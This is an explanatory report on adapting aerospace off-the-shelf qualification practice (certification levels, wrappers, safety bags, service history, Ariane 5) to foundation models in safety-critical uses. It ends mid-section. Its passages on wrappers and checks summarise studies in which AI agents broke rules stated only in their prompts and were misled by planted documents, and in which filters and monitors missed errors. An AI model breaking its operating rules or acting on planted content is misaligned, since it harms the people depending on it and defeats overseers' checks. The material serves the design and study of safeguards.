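# Qualifying general-purpose AI models for safety-critical use: what carries over from aerospace practice with off-the-shelf components

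## How safety-critical equipment is approved, and why off-the-shelf parts do not fit

A foundation model is a large artificial-intelligence (AI) model that its developer trains on broad data and that other companies then adapt to many tasks. The main example is language models, which take in text and produce text. Their developers built them for a general market, but Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that they have become good enough that companies may choose them over custom software for narrow jobs. Some of those jobs are safety-critical, meaning that a mistake can injure or kill someone.

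Aerospace engineers have faced a similar problem since the 1990s. They put commercial chips and operating systems into aircraft and spacecraft, although these products were not developed to aviation standards. Such parts are called commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) components. To see why they are awkward, the reader needs to know what a regulator normally expects.

### Certification and qualification

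Certification is a regulator's formal finding that a product meets the safety rules. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, engines and propellers. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that it never certifies software separately, because the hazards come from the software's surroundings. The same program might be harmless on a seat-back screen but deadly in an autopilot.

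A part inside the aircraft needs qualification, which means that the integrator must show it is fit for one stated use within the larger system, whatever its origin. The integrator is the company that builds the part into the system and answers for the result. For heat and vibration, the job is fairly simple. The integrator tests the equipment under set conditions and installs it only where conditions are no harsher, following a rule in the FAA's guidance on system safety for large aeroplanes, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The supplier, here a chip maker, software vendor or AI developer, may have no dealings with the regulator. In a survey for the FAA, *Commercial Off-The-Shelf (COTS) Avionics Software Study*, Krodel (2001) reports that some vendors said "our software is FAA certified", although no such certificate exists.

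### From the worst outcome to a number

To get approval for the part of an autopilot that holds altitude, for example, engineers first describe its environment (the aircraft, the weather, the sensors and how they fail) and what it must do. Then they look for hazards, such as the nose pitching down without a command, write safety requirements that limit each hazard, and check that the requirements cover all of them. They design, build and verify the autopilot only after that. In Bloomfield and Rushby's description of the process, the last step is a safety case, a structured argument that the evidence shows acceptable safety.

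The amount of evidence the regulator requires depends on the worst effect a failure could have. The FAA sorts failure conditions into five classes, each with a tolerated probability and a corresponding assurance level, which sets how rigorously a component must be developed and checked.

| Class of failure | Effect | Tolerated average probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
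| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to do its tasks reliably | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort | About 10⁻³ or less, with no calculation needed | D |
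| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

The probability is the average number of failures per flight hour. Engineers calculate it by dividing the number of failures they expect over the life of every aircraft of the type by the total hours those aircraft will fly. At 10⁻⁹, or once in a billion hours, nobody expects the failure to happen during the life of the fleet. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives a simple derivation of this figure, which starts from a goal of less than one accident in ten million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour) from all the aircraft's systems together. It assumes that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. Dividing the goal equally among them gives each condition 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour. The 100 is an assumed round number, and the FAA treats its numbers as guidelines that supplement engineering judgement.

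The FAA also rules out any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however rare that failure is, so critical functions need backups. If two independent channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, the probability that both fail in the same hour is about 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰. This multiplication is valid only if the channels are independent. If the applicant cannot show that they are, the FAA counts their joint failure as a single failure.

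### Why software has no failure rate

This arithmetic suits parts that wear out, because a manufacturer can run a few hundred pumps and count how many break. Software does not wear out. Any mistake in it is present from the day of release and takes effect whenever the triggering input arrives, in every copy that receives it. The FAA therefore distinguishes errors from failures. A mistake in requirements, design or implementation is an error, which may cause a failure but does not count as one, so software gets no failure rate of its own. Some engineers have tried to derive one from random testing, but Krodel found considerable controversy over the practice, and a billion hours of testing would take one computer more than 100,000 years.

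Engineers traditionally caught errors by testing a system exhaustively, and the FAA still accepts this for simple systems. Complex systems have too many states to list or would take too long to test fully. For these, the applicant may rely on development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors during development. The worse the possible failure, the more of this work the FAA expects.

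The accepted standards are DO-178C for software and DO-254 for complex electronic hardware, both from the American standards body RTCA. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes the software standard as a set of objectives, activities for meeting them, and descriptions of the evidence that they have been met. In outline, the developer writes requirements for the software, refines them step by step into code, and tests the code against them. Trace links connect each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, so a reviewer can find missing features and any code that has no requirement behind it.

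Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. Level B also requires them to take every decision both ways. Level A adds "modified condition/decision coverage", which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For a rule such as "if the wheels are down and the speed is low", this takes at least three tests. Someone other than the author must also do part of the checking. In DO-178B, the edition then in force, Krodel counted 66 objectives at level A, 25 of which required this independence, and 65 at level B, 15 of which required it.

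The FAA can ask to see any of the resulting records. A developer who changes approved software has to analyse what the change affects and repeat any verification the analysis calls for. DO-254 applies similar reasoning to chips. According to Krodel's summary of a companion hardware study, completely verifying a complex component is very difficult and sometimes impossible, so the hardware designer must also show a process that guards against design errors.

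None of this measures safety directly, and a well-documented program could still contain a fatal mistake. The best argument for the system is its safety record. Bloomfield and Rushby state that no accident of a modern aircraft has been caused by a failure to verify the implementation against its safety requirements. They trace the fault to an earlier step, in which engineers check whether the safety requirements cover the hazards. For example, the designers of MCAS, the flight-control software involved in fatal 737 crashes, had not dealt with the fault of a single sensor. We cannot tell from the record which of the 66 objectives contributed to it, so there is reason to be wary of dropping any of them.

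### What a commercial product arrives without

Krodel defines COTS software broadly, as a product from outside the company whose development history the user does not know or cannot obtain. The FAA survey lists the difficulties this missing history causes under DO-178B. Most of them also apply, sometimes more severely, to a foundation model that a company accesses through the supplier's online API.

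| What the integrator needs | Commercial software, after Krodel | Foundation model behind a supplier's interface |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements, design and test records | The vendor may never have written them, or will not share them | The supplier publishes selected test results and keeps most training data and methods private |
| Confidence in the development process | The vendor may refuse an assessment, and general quality ratings do not satisfy DO-178B | The supplier rarely lets a buyer audit how it trained the model |
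| A known set of functions | The product has functions the aircraft does not need, and others that arise from mistakes | The model can do a great many things the aircraft does not need, and nobody has a full list |
| The conditions the designer had in mind | Often not known precisely, so mismatches with the aircraft are hard to find | Almost any text |
| Reports of known errors | Vendors may track them loosely, and users are reluctant to report | Suppliers hear of many bad answers and publish no complete list |
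| A fixed version | Evidence belongs to one version and one configuration | The supplier may be able to change the model, or the filters around it, without the integrator's consent |
| Control over new releases | Each release needs its own evaluation | Suppliers bring out new models within months and withdraw old ones |

If a model's weights (the numbers set during training) can be downloaded, the integrator can keep a copy and refuse updates, which removes much of the trouble in the last two rows.

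One avionics company in the survey made good progress towards using RTXC, a small commercial operating system, for a level D function, although it had only the compiled program and the user's manual. The company used only selected RTXC functions, tested them against the manual and planned to stay with one version. Its engineers worried that two tasks of equal priority might run in the same time slice and make the behaviour unpredictable, so they gave every task a different priority.

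These workarounds become inadequate at higher levels. At level D, Krodel judged, many ordinary products could comply if the integrator could keep them from disturbing more critical software on the same computer. Level C requires statement coverage, and an outsider may have to reconstruct the design from the program to achieve it, which can take as much effort as writing the software from scratch. At levels A and B, typical products did not meet the objectives, and many of the vendors did not recognise the term "modified condition/decision coverage". One maker of large airframes used no commercial software in its in-house systems. According to the hardware study, commercial chips would probably also fall short at levels A and B without additional assurance by other means.

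The vendors were reluctant partly for financial reasons. Krodel found them happy to give validation data to makers of medical devices, who bought in quantity and at high mark-ups, but avionics makers offered too small a return. An AI developer with hundreds of millions of ordinary users probably has no stronger motive than these vendors had to keep records for a few aircraft builders.

### Where a foundation model differs

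A cooperative supplier could fill many of the gaps in the table by opening its files. Some would remain even then.

Nobody has written down what correct behaviour is for a general-purpose AI model, and for open-ended tasks it is hard to see how anybody could. A sine function or a task scheduler has a right answer for each input, so an integrator can write tests even without any documents. A request to summarise a maintenance log has many acceptable answers and countless bad ones. The integrator can specify a narrow use, for example that the output must be one of five fault codes and must match the code an expert would choose. This specifies the function in the aircraft, but the model itself still has no specification. Bloomfield and Rushby add that a supplier who does not know the eventual application can hardly describe the environment, find the hazards or write the safety requirements.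 All of this work falls to whoever builds the application, and Bloomfield and Rushby place the failures of modern aircraft at this stage.

Open-ended inputs also undermine the usual method of limiting the number of tests. Testers divide the possible inputs into classes that the program should treat alike, try a few from each class and concentrate on the boundaries between classes. Krodel notes that this method can miss faults even in ordinary software. With free text, nobody knows where the boundaries are, and two sentences that mean the same to a reader may lead a model to different answers.

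The deepest difference is that a trained model's behaviour comes from data. The FAA's plan for admitting AI to aircraft, the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, describes the resulting problem with tracing requirements. A designer cannot derive requirements that describe a trained network or show that its weights cover the higher-level requirements. The FAA's example is a network with thousands of weights, and large language models have billions. Engineers also cannot easily list the ways such a part may fail, because its odd behaviour may not be identifiable beforehand. The FAA concludes that existing software and hardware guidance "is not adequate" for learned AI. An FAA research plan adds that repeatable testing is also unsuitable or unfeasible for many AI technologies.

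Structural coverage also loses most of its meaning for a language model, which typically runs much the same arithmetic whatever the prompt. A handful of tests could execute nearly every line of its code and show almost nothing about whether its answers are right. Testers have to rely on black-box methods such as random inputs and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), which Bloomfield and Rushby judge to give very low confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby would rather base assurance on the design around the model, for instance on a simple, trusted device that checks its output.

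The FAA expects its existing rules to be adequate for AI that stops learning before it enters service. Those rules require equipment to do its job and its failures to stay within limits, but there is no agreed way to show that AI complies. DO-178C has always been only one acceptable means of showing compliance, so an applicant may propose another. Krodel wanted any alternative to give as much confidence as the normal process, and warned that developers would quickly abandon the normal process if a cheaper one gave the same confidence.

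EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation regulator, suggests that an AI tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but that a tool whose output people rely on unchecked should be qualified in proportion to the risk. Integrators of commercial parts have tried several substitutes for the evidence they could not get, including wrappers (trusted code that restricts a component's inputs and checks its outputs), records of past use, isolation and backups. Qualifying foundation models requires settling which of these can replace the missing evidence, and for which uses.

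## Windows NT in an aircraft: limiting and wrapping commercial software

One product in Krodel's survey ran on Windows NT, Microsoft's 1990s operating system for office computers. A supplier to a maker of small aircraft had gotten the product approved at level D, where a failure has only minor effects. The product was part of a level C application, and a partition kept its faults from spreading to the more critical software. By 2001 the supplier had sold over 200 units, and the system had been in use for more than three years.

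Microsoft took no part in the approval, and the supplier did not ask for requirements, design documents or code. The supplier relied on a scheme for protecting its own data instead of following the traditional route through DO-178B. It stayed with one version, Service Pack 4, for several years and planned to study Microsoft's summary of changes before accepting any upgrade. All of NT's functions remained in place, but the supplier's software called only those that its engineers thought suited to safe operation. They considered wrapping some parts of NT but decided that the data protection already covered their concerns. Krodel counts the data protection as a kind of wrapper, though its designers did not intend it to deal with unwanted features of the operating system.

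One drawback of choosing NT was that it determined much of the product's hardware and software architecture. The company had also hoped to hire from the large pool of NT programmers, but few of them knew avionics and rigorous development. It conceded that desktop products are generally poor candidates for aircraft, and it intended to seek development data from Microsoft before trying for a higher level. The approval seems to have depended more on the limited consequences of a failure and on the partition than on the company's knowledge of NT's internals.

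The company that used RTXC at level D, with little more than its manual to go on, was in a similar position. RTXC came in loadable pieces, so the engineers could leave out functions they did not want. They tested it only under normal conditions and did no stress testing (overloading a component to see how it fails), so they had little evidence of how it would behave under strain. According to Krodel, the American nuclear regulator was very concerned about this gap in commercial products generally.

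### Using part of a product

Both companies practised what Krodel calls restriction of functionality. The integrator chooses the functions it needs and writes requirements for those alone, which become the basis for approving the product. It then enforces the restriction through coding rules, build settings that leave functions out, or checks while the program runs, and verifies that the enforcement works. For example, one operating-system vendor allowed applications to claim memory only at start-up and barred them from releasing it, because changing memory use in flight could create a hazard.

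The unused functions are still a concern because something might activate them by accident. DO-178B distinguishes dead code, which nothing can reach because of a design error, from deactivated code, which belongs to the product but is not enabled in operation. An integrator can make a good case that code is deactivated if it can identify the code and show that no execution path reaches it.

Without the vendor's records, finding those paths may require reverse engineering, which means reconstructing the design from the finished program. One vendor produced a table that linked its compiled code to regenerated source code and the original header information. Such a table shows the program's structure and helps a tester measure coverage, but nobody can be sure that the reconstruction is free of errors. The FAA later sponsored a separate study of reverse engineering. It lists that study and Krodel's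 in its *Research Reports*, whose findings are not official policy.

### Wrappers and the safety bag

Krodel describes three types of wrapper, which protect different things.

- A porthole wrapper is a small set of interfaces, written by the integrator, through which the rest of the system must call the component. It checks the values going in. This prevents misuse of the component but gives little protection from the component's own mistakes.
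- A shell wrapper encloses the component to protect everything around it. To build one, the integrator needs detailed knowledge of how the component touches the rest of the system, and buyers of commercial software often lack it.
- A worm wrapper protects data on its way through a component. The integrator might encrypt a message before handing it to a commercial network driver, then decrypt it and check for damage on the other side. The NT data protection scheme probably resembled this type most.

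A safety bag is a separate computer, built to a different specification, that monitors the main system to keep it out of unsafe states or return it to a safe one. A related technique, model following, compares the component's output with that of a much simpler stand-in, which can even be a look-up table. Krodel doubted that any of these techniques could satisfy DO-178B alone and advised integrators to combine several.

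### Why levels C and D were within reach

An outsider can supply most of what is needed for level D: requirements for the functions in use, tests of those requirements on the target computer, and a sound partition. In 1999 the FAA also excused previously developed software at level D from three objectives, mostly about tracing requirements. Besides statement coverage, level C requires defined development standards and checks on how parts of the program exchange data and control. Reverse engineering can provide some of this evidence.

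Levels A and B require evidence that is difficult to recreate after development. Independent reviewers must have examined the requirements, design and code, but the documents they should have reviewed may no longer exist. Level B drops only one of level A's objectives, the strictest coverage measure, and Krodel thought this did little to help commercial products.

The barrier was missing evidence more than commercial origin. The vendor Enea was preparing safety plans, test specifications and code reviews for its operating system OSE, and reported that a level B application was close to certification. An integrator can also reduce the level a component needs by changing the design around it. For example, if a trusted device blocks every dangerous output, a failure of the component has milder effects. Reducing the required level is the most promising use of a wrapper for a language model, whose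 supplier cannot produce level A records even if it wants to.

### Exact checks on a language model

A language model is in one respect easier to wrap than an operating system. NT interacted with memory, disks and other programs at many points, whereas a model without tools produces only text, which a wrapper can intercept at a single point. The worm wrapper has no useful equivalent for a model, because it checks that data comes out unchanged and a model is meant to transform its input. The remaining options are to restrict the model's input and check its output.

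Some output checks can be exact, blocking everything forbidden and passing everything permitted. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that, for a model that can produce every possible text, an exact filter exists if and only if an algorithm can decide whether a text breaks the rule. Such an algorithm can itself serve as the filter. Conversely, given an exact filter, one can decide whether any text breaks the rule by searching for a prompt that makes the model produce it and checking whether the filter blocks the text. If no deciding algorithm exists, every filter is wrong about infinitely many texts, because engineers could correct a finite number of mistakes with a list and make the filter exact.

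A ban on certain phrases passes this test, but bans on false statements of arithmetic or on programs that would ever take a harmful action fail it. The theorem does not directly cover a model with a maximum output length. An exact filter for such a model exists in principle, but no general method will find it. The theorem also does not set a minimum error rate in ordinary use. In practice, it helps show where an integrator can hope for a guarantee. Amer and colleagues also show that a monitor can exactly enforce a ban on named actions if it observes every action and can stop each one. This favours controlling a model's actions at the system boundary, much as a safety bag would.

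Many useful rules are of this kind. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examined rules for three AI agents (models that act by calling software tools): an airline service desk, a car's voice assistant and a medical records assistant. Ordinary program code could enforce 93 of the 126 applicable rules, or 74%, and 88 of those needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it. When the rules were only in the prompt, the agents broke enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks. Enforcing them in code removed a large class of these violations without reducing the number of tasks completed, perhaps because a blocked agent received an error message and tried something else.

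The 74% comes from a favourable sample. Only seven of the 80 agent safety benchmarks that Hong and colleagues reviewed stated verifiable rules, and they chose two of their three sets from those seven. They asked a language model to write verifiable rules for the third. The rules that code could not enforce concerned tone, invented information, the order of steps, and common sense.

An exact check can also draw on outside facts. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* describes MEDIC, a system that extracts up to nine components from a prescription and compares them with a medication catalogue. If MEDIC extracts "apply" for a tablet and the catalogue has "take", it stops and makes no suggestion. This is model following with a look-up table. For many drugs the catalogue holds only some of the nine values, so the check is exact but covers only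 those values.

*FLY-EVAL++* (2026) sets out fixed checks for language models that predict flight data. The checks cover missing fields, physically inconsistent values, and breaches of safety limits. The protocol is for evaluating models on the ground, but similar code could run in a wrapper. Engineers would have to write new limits for each use.

None of these checks shows that an answer within the limits is correct. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 21 models could extract facts from text into a fixed form. Nearly all the answers had a valid format, but the best model got only 83.0% of the values right from ordinary text, and the best result from meeting transcripts was 23.7%. The scoring was strict ("United States" counted as wrong where the key had "American"), and models ran with their reasoning switched off or turned down where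 possible. The figures therefore probably understate what current models can do, but they still show a clear gap between producing a valid format and filling it with correct values.

Forcing a model to use a valid format does little to make its tool calls correct. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports tests in which software restricted models to validly formatted tool calls. For two models whose calls were already valid, correctness did not change. For a third, Qwen3-8B, the share of valid calls rose by 15.5 percentage points and the share of correct calls by 5.5.

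### Checks that must judge meaning

Exact checks can block every rule violation and still let harmful answers through. In *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026) tested a medical language model with five rule-based gates on 2,935 scenarios built from hospital records at three American sites. When the gates could not repair an answer, the system withheld it and referred the case to a clinician. None of the answers that reached the user broke a rule. An emergency physician then reviewed 30 of these answers without knowing the gates' results and rated five as potentially harmful, two of them catastrophically so. The errors included a misread laboratory result and a missed neurological emergency. With one reviewer and 30 answers, the true rate of harmful answers could be anywhere from about 7% to 34%.

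The obvious remedy is to have a second model judge the content. Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, using six agents that wrote simulated radiology records. Each agent worked through 91 versions of 48 invented cases, many of which contained a plausible but misleading outside document. The table gives the share of attempts in which the agent recorded at least one serious error, such as the wrong side of the body.

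| Safeguards | Attempts with a serious error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary access permissions only | 19.4% |
| Permissions and 11 exact rules | 16.7% |
| Permissions, exact rules and a model that checks each entry | 13.2% |

The benefit of the exact rules alone is uncertain, as the confidence interval runs from a fall of 6.1 points to a rise of 0.5. Both layers together reduced errors by about a third, but about two thirds of the actions they blocked were correct. The agents could revise and resubmit, so they completed as many tasks as before. In a working hospital, though, each needless block would require another attempt or take up somebody's time.

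The agents opened the misleading document in 83% of the cases that contained one, whether or not they went on to make a mistake, so the remaining errors came mostly from believing false information rather than overlooking it. In a small trial with two of the agents, Eminovic and colleagues replaced the checker with a stronger model and saw no further reduction in errors. A document convincing enough to mislead the agent can presumably mislead its checker too. The cases were synthetic, so the percentages don't indicate error rates in practice.

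Other recent measurements show that filters involve a trade-off between missed errors and false alarms. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested input filters on 1,100 high-risk medical questions and 1,000 harmless ones. *HalluPeer* (2026) tested detectors of invented content on real scientific peer reviews containing 20 known cases. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) compared an automatic detector of false figures in financial text with human labels on 50 samples.

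| Filter and material | Bad items missed | Good items blocked or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-1B, medical questions (*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*) | 1.4% | 7.4% |
| OpenAI's moderation model, the same questions | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Specially trained Qwen3-32B, peer reviews (*HalluPeer*) | 0 of 20 | 22.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, the same reviews | 3 of 20 | 0.3% |
| Automatic detector, overt false figures (*When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*) | 1.1% | 13.0% |

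The financial detector missed 46.6% of errors in the size of a number, a kind of mistake that would worry an engineer in a fuel quantity or torque setting. Filters also interrupt everyday use. The filter versions in *PGuard* (2026) blocked 3.7% to 5.1% of harmless text queries from real traffic, and 2.3% to 2.8% of harmless responses.

For a rough comparison of these numbers with the aviation targets, suppose that a model gives one answer per flight hour, that one answer in 50 is wrong, and that a checker catches 85% of the errors, as Claude Opus 4.7 did with the peer reviews. Undetected errors then occur 0.02 × 0.15 = 0.003 times per hour, three times the 10⁻³ tolerated for a minor failure. A checker that caught 99% would bring the rate down to 0.0002, which meets the target for a minor failure but is 20 times the target for a major one. Both results assume that the checker performs as well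 on the model's real mistakes as it did in testing, which the radiology results give reason to doubt. The FAA does not assign failure rates to software, so these figures only indicate the size of the gap.

Someone also has to decide which rules to check with exact code and which with a judging model. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, asked four language models to sort conditions taken from regulations and from an agent's operating rules. The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases and poorly on regulatory text. On the agent's own rules, they wrongly assigned to fixed code 29% to 71% of the conditions that needed judgement. A condition such as "the disclosure is adequate" would then get a mechanical check that could not settle it, and nobody would look further. Rhodes used a language model's labels as the correct answers for the real rules, so the percentages are uncertain. An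 aircraft integrator can avoid most of the problem by having engineers sort the rules once, at design time.

When a system uses both fixed code and a judging model as checks, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) recommends that a rejection by the code always override an approval by the model. The model can then make the system stricter but cannot undo the guarantees that the code's exact checks provide.

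### Switching off an ability

An integrator could leave an RTXC function out of the aircraft because the function had its own code. A language model has no separate part for writing poetry or giving legal advice, because these abilities share the same weights, and almost any input might draw on them. The closest thing to deactivation inside the model is unlearning, further training meant to remove chosen knowledge and leave the rest intact.

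The survey *SoK* (2025) concludes that existing unlearning methods tend to hide what a model knows rather than erase it, and that the knowledge can return after fine-tuning (additional training for a particular use) on harmless data. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) cites cases where it returned even though the new data was unrelated to the removed subject, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also describes current techniques as fragile. An integrator who fine-tunes a model on maintenance manuals might therefore unintentionally revive an ability that the supplier had suppressed, and tests done before the fine-tuning would no longer apply.

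Fine-tuning can also disturb other behaviour. When Wu and colleagues trained a small model on 1,920 examples of safe clinical answers, its rate of rule violations without the gates rose by 13 to 38 points on three benchmarks. The training had damaged its ability to produce the required format, and 400 further examples repaired it. On a fourth benchmark, the same kind of training halved the violations. The gates kept the rate among delivered answers at or below 1.7% throughout the damage and repair. This is an advantage of wrappers, which continue to enforce their rules when the component behind them changes.

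It is also unclear how anyone would prove that a model has lost an ability. An engineer can trace every path to a deactivated function in ordinary code, but people testing a model can report only that they failed to bring the ability out. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compares twelve unlearning methods, mostly with automatic scores, and lists several kinds of test it did not cover. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) uses as its gold standard a model that never learned the unwanted ability, which only a supplier, or an integrator able to train its own model, could provide.

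The NT supplier left the unwanted functions in place and relied on protection around them. An integrator can do the same with a language model by giving it only the tools it needs and accepting only a short list of outputs. If the system accepts only five fault codes, for example, nothing else the model writes can reach the aircraft. The model can still return the wrong code, so the integrator has to set the assurance level by the worst effect that any code on the list could have.

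## Ariane 5 and the argument from past use

A wrapper can restrict a model's output to five fault codes, but the integrator still needs evidence that the model will choose the right one. Past use is an obvious source. Krodel lists service history, a record of past use offered as evidence that a component is reliable, among the more popular substitutes for missing development records. Suppliers of language models can point to enormous amounts of use, but the loss of an Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 shows why the amount of use alone is poor evidence of reliability.

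### Flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The fault was in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) describes the system's design, particularly its software, as practically the same as the one already in service on Ariane 4.

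Before launch, the unit aligns itself by finding the vertical and north while the rocket stands still. The alignment software kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, when its results no longer meant anything. On Ariane 4, this allowed the launch team to restart a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and did not need the feature. Its engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software, presumably because they thought it unwise to change something that worked.

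One step of the alignment converted a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer, which has a maximum value of 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the number became too large. The conversion failed, and the unit shut down its processor, as its specification required after any such error. The engineers had designed the shutdown for random hardware faults, which a backup unit can cover. But the backup had identical hardware and software, and it had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then received a diagnostic pattern from the failed unit, treated it as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

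The engineers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables that could overflow. They protected four and left three unprotected to keep the processor's workload under 80%. They believed the three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of horizontal velocity on Ariane 4. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had checked the belief against trajectory data, and the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification. A ground test with simulated Ariane 5 accelerations would have exposed the fault. The full simulations of the rocket used a software model in place of the real units, partly because the team regarded the units as already qualified.

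Ariane 4's flights were sound evidence about Ariane 4, but more of them would not have revealed the overflow, because that rocket could not reach the velocity that triggered it. A component's record of use is evidence only about how it will perform in similar conditions. The inquiry board wanted suppliers to state all restrictions on the use of their equipment, and engineers to identify and check the code's hidden assumptions about input values. It also recommended that no software function run in flight unless the flight needs it.

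Engineers had the code and could have compared Ariane 4 and Ariane 5 variable by variable. A language model has no list of variables with known limits, so the integrator can compare only the outward features of the old and new uses, such as subject, wording and length, without knowing which of them matter.

*Software Service History Handbook* (Ferrell and Ferrell, 2002), a guide written for the FAA, adds the case of the Patriot missile system, which failed to intercept a Scud missile at Dhahran in 1991. Its designers expected it to defend against aircraft for a few hours at a time. In the Gulf War, operators ran it for days against missiles, and an uncorrected clock drift grew until the system could no longer intercept them. The software still behaved as specified. Ferrell and Ferrell think a study of the new operating conditions could have caught the Ariane fault, but that the Patriot fault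 would have been hard to detect because the system's whole task had changed.

### What aviation accepts as service history

Under DO-178B and its successor, DO-178C, applicants can use service history as an alternative way to meet some objectives. DO-178B defines service history as an unbroken period of operation in a known environment, during which failures are recorded. The period must be unbroken so that applicants cannot leave out bad or idle spells. Ferrell and Ferrell turned the standard's criteria into worksheets on error reporting, operation, computing environment and time.

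The record of past use has to belong to identified versions of the software. When some users install a patch and others do not, their records cover different versions, and only records for versions clearly similar to the intended one count. The earlier users must also have used the functions that the aircraft needs, preferably in abnormal as well as normal conditions. Ferrell and Ferrell give the example of a program with 10,000 copies in use, of which only 10 are in settings like the proposed one. This greatly reduces the experience available for calculating an error rate.

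Error reports are often unreliable. Users stop reporting a problem once they find a way around it, and vendors may not ask for repeat reports of a fault. A vendor may also fix a harmless fault that annoys many customers before a dangerous one that affects a few. The worksheets include a question about whether the product displays a message when it goes wrong, because some programs carry on with wrong results and give no sign of failure, as language models routinely do.

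Hours of use can also be misleading. A function that runs only during landing does not run while the aircraft cruises, so the number of landings is a better measure of its use. A committee working on guidance for ground systems tried to set a minimum length of service history for each level of criticality, but its members could not agree.

Even a good service history replaces only part of the usual evidence. About 60% of DO-178B's objectives concern verification, and service history can replace several kinds of testing, but it gives no direct evidence of how the vendor planned and developed the product. Ferrell and Ferrell expect service history to work best for simple, less critical systems with plentiful records from nearly the same use, and they doubt that it suits highly critical ones.

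The FAA is similarly cautious about the software tools that engineers use to design chips. Its *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (AC 20-152A, 2022) tells applicants not to qualify a design tool on its history alone, though a relevant history may fill particular gaps in the other evidence. It also warns that credit from a custom chip's earlier approval may lapse if the chip gets a new function or use, or if its failure would now have worse effects. An AI model that writes chip designs would presumably count as a design tool, so its popularity with programmers could not by itself qualify it.

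### How much failure-free use is enough

If a component fails with the same probability p in every use, and the uses are independent, the chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest plausible failure rate, or 95% upper bound, is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so the bound is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one record in 20 of this length would be free of failures. With one failure in n uses, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

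The table applies the formula to the FAA's tolerated failure rates, again only to show the scale of the problem.

| Tolerated rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one unit running continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ (minor) | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁵ (major) | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁷ (hazardous) | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁹ (catastrophic) | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

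A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years to collect 3 billion hours.

In 1993, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long testers would have to wait to see one failure. A system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing in a ten-hour flight runs for an average of about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before it fails. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait to 114 years, but testers can rarely afford more than ten.

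Butler and Finelli also asked whether testers could save time by extrapolating from their progress in removing bugs. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Testing takes less time for systems that receive few inputs. A flight-control computer handles ten or more a second. If a system received one a day and testers could run each in a tenth of a second, the expected test time would drop from over a million years to 1.3 years. A model that answers occasional maintenance questions is closer to the one-a-day system. At one question per flight hour, the figure for major failures corresponds to 300,000 test questions, which many copies of a model could answer quickly. But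 somebody must also know the right answer to each, and Butler and Finelli note that checking an output often takes longer than producing it. The model would also have to get all 300,000 right, and the extraction tests described earlier suggest that current models would fall far short.

Cheaper computing has shifted the difficulty in the same direction for ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that engineers can now simulate very long periods of operation, which leaves more doubt about whether the simulation and the program that checks the results are correct.

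Standards differ on whether to attempt such calculations. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general industrial standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but states that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. The committee behind DO-178B examined ways to estimate the probability of remaining errors and did not have enough confidence in any of them.

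### Credit for what is already known

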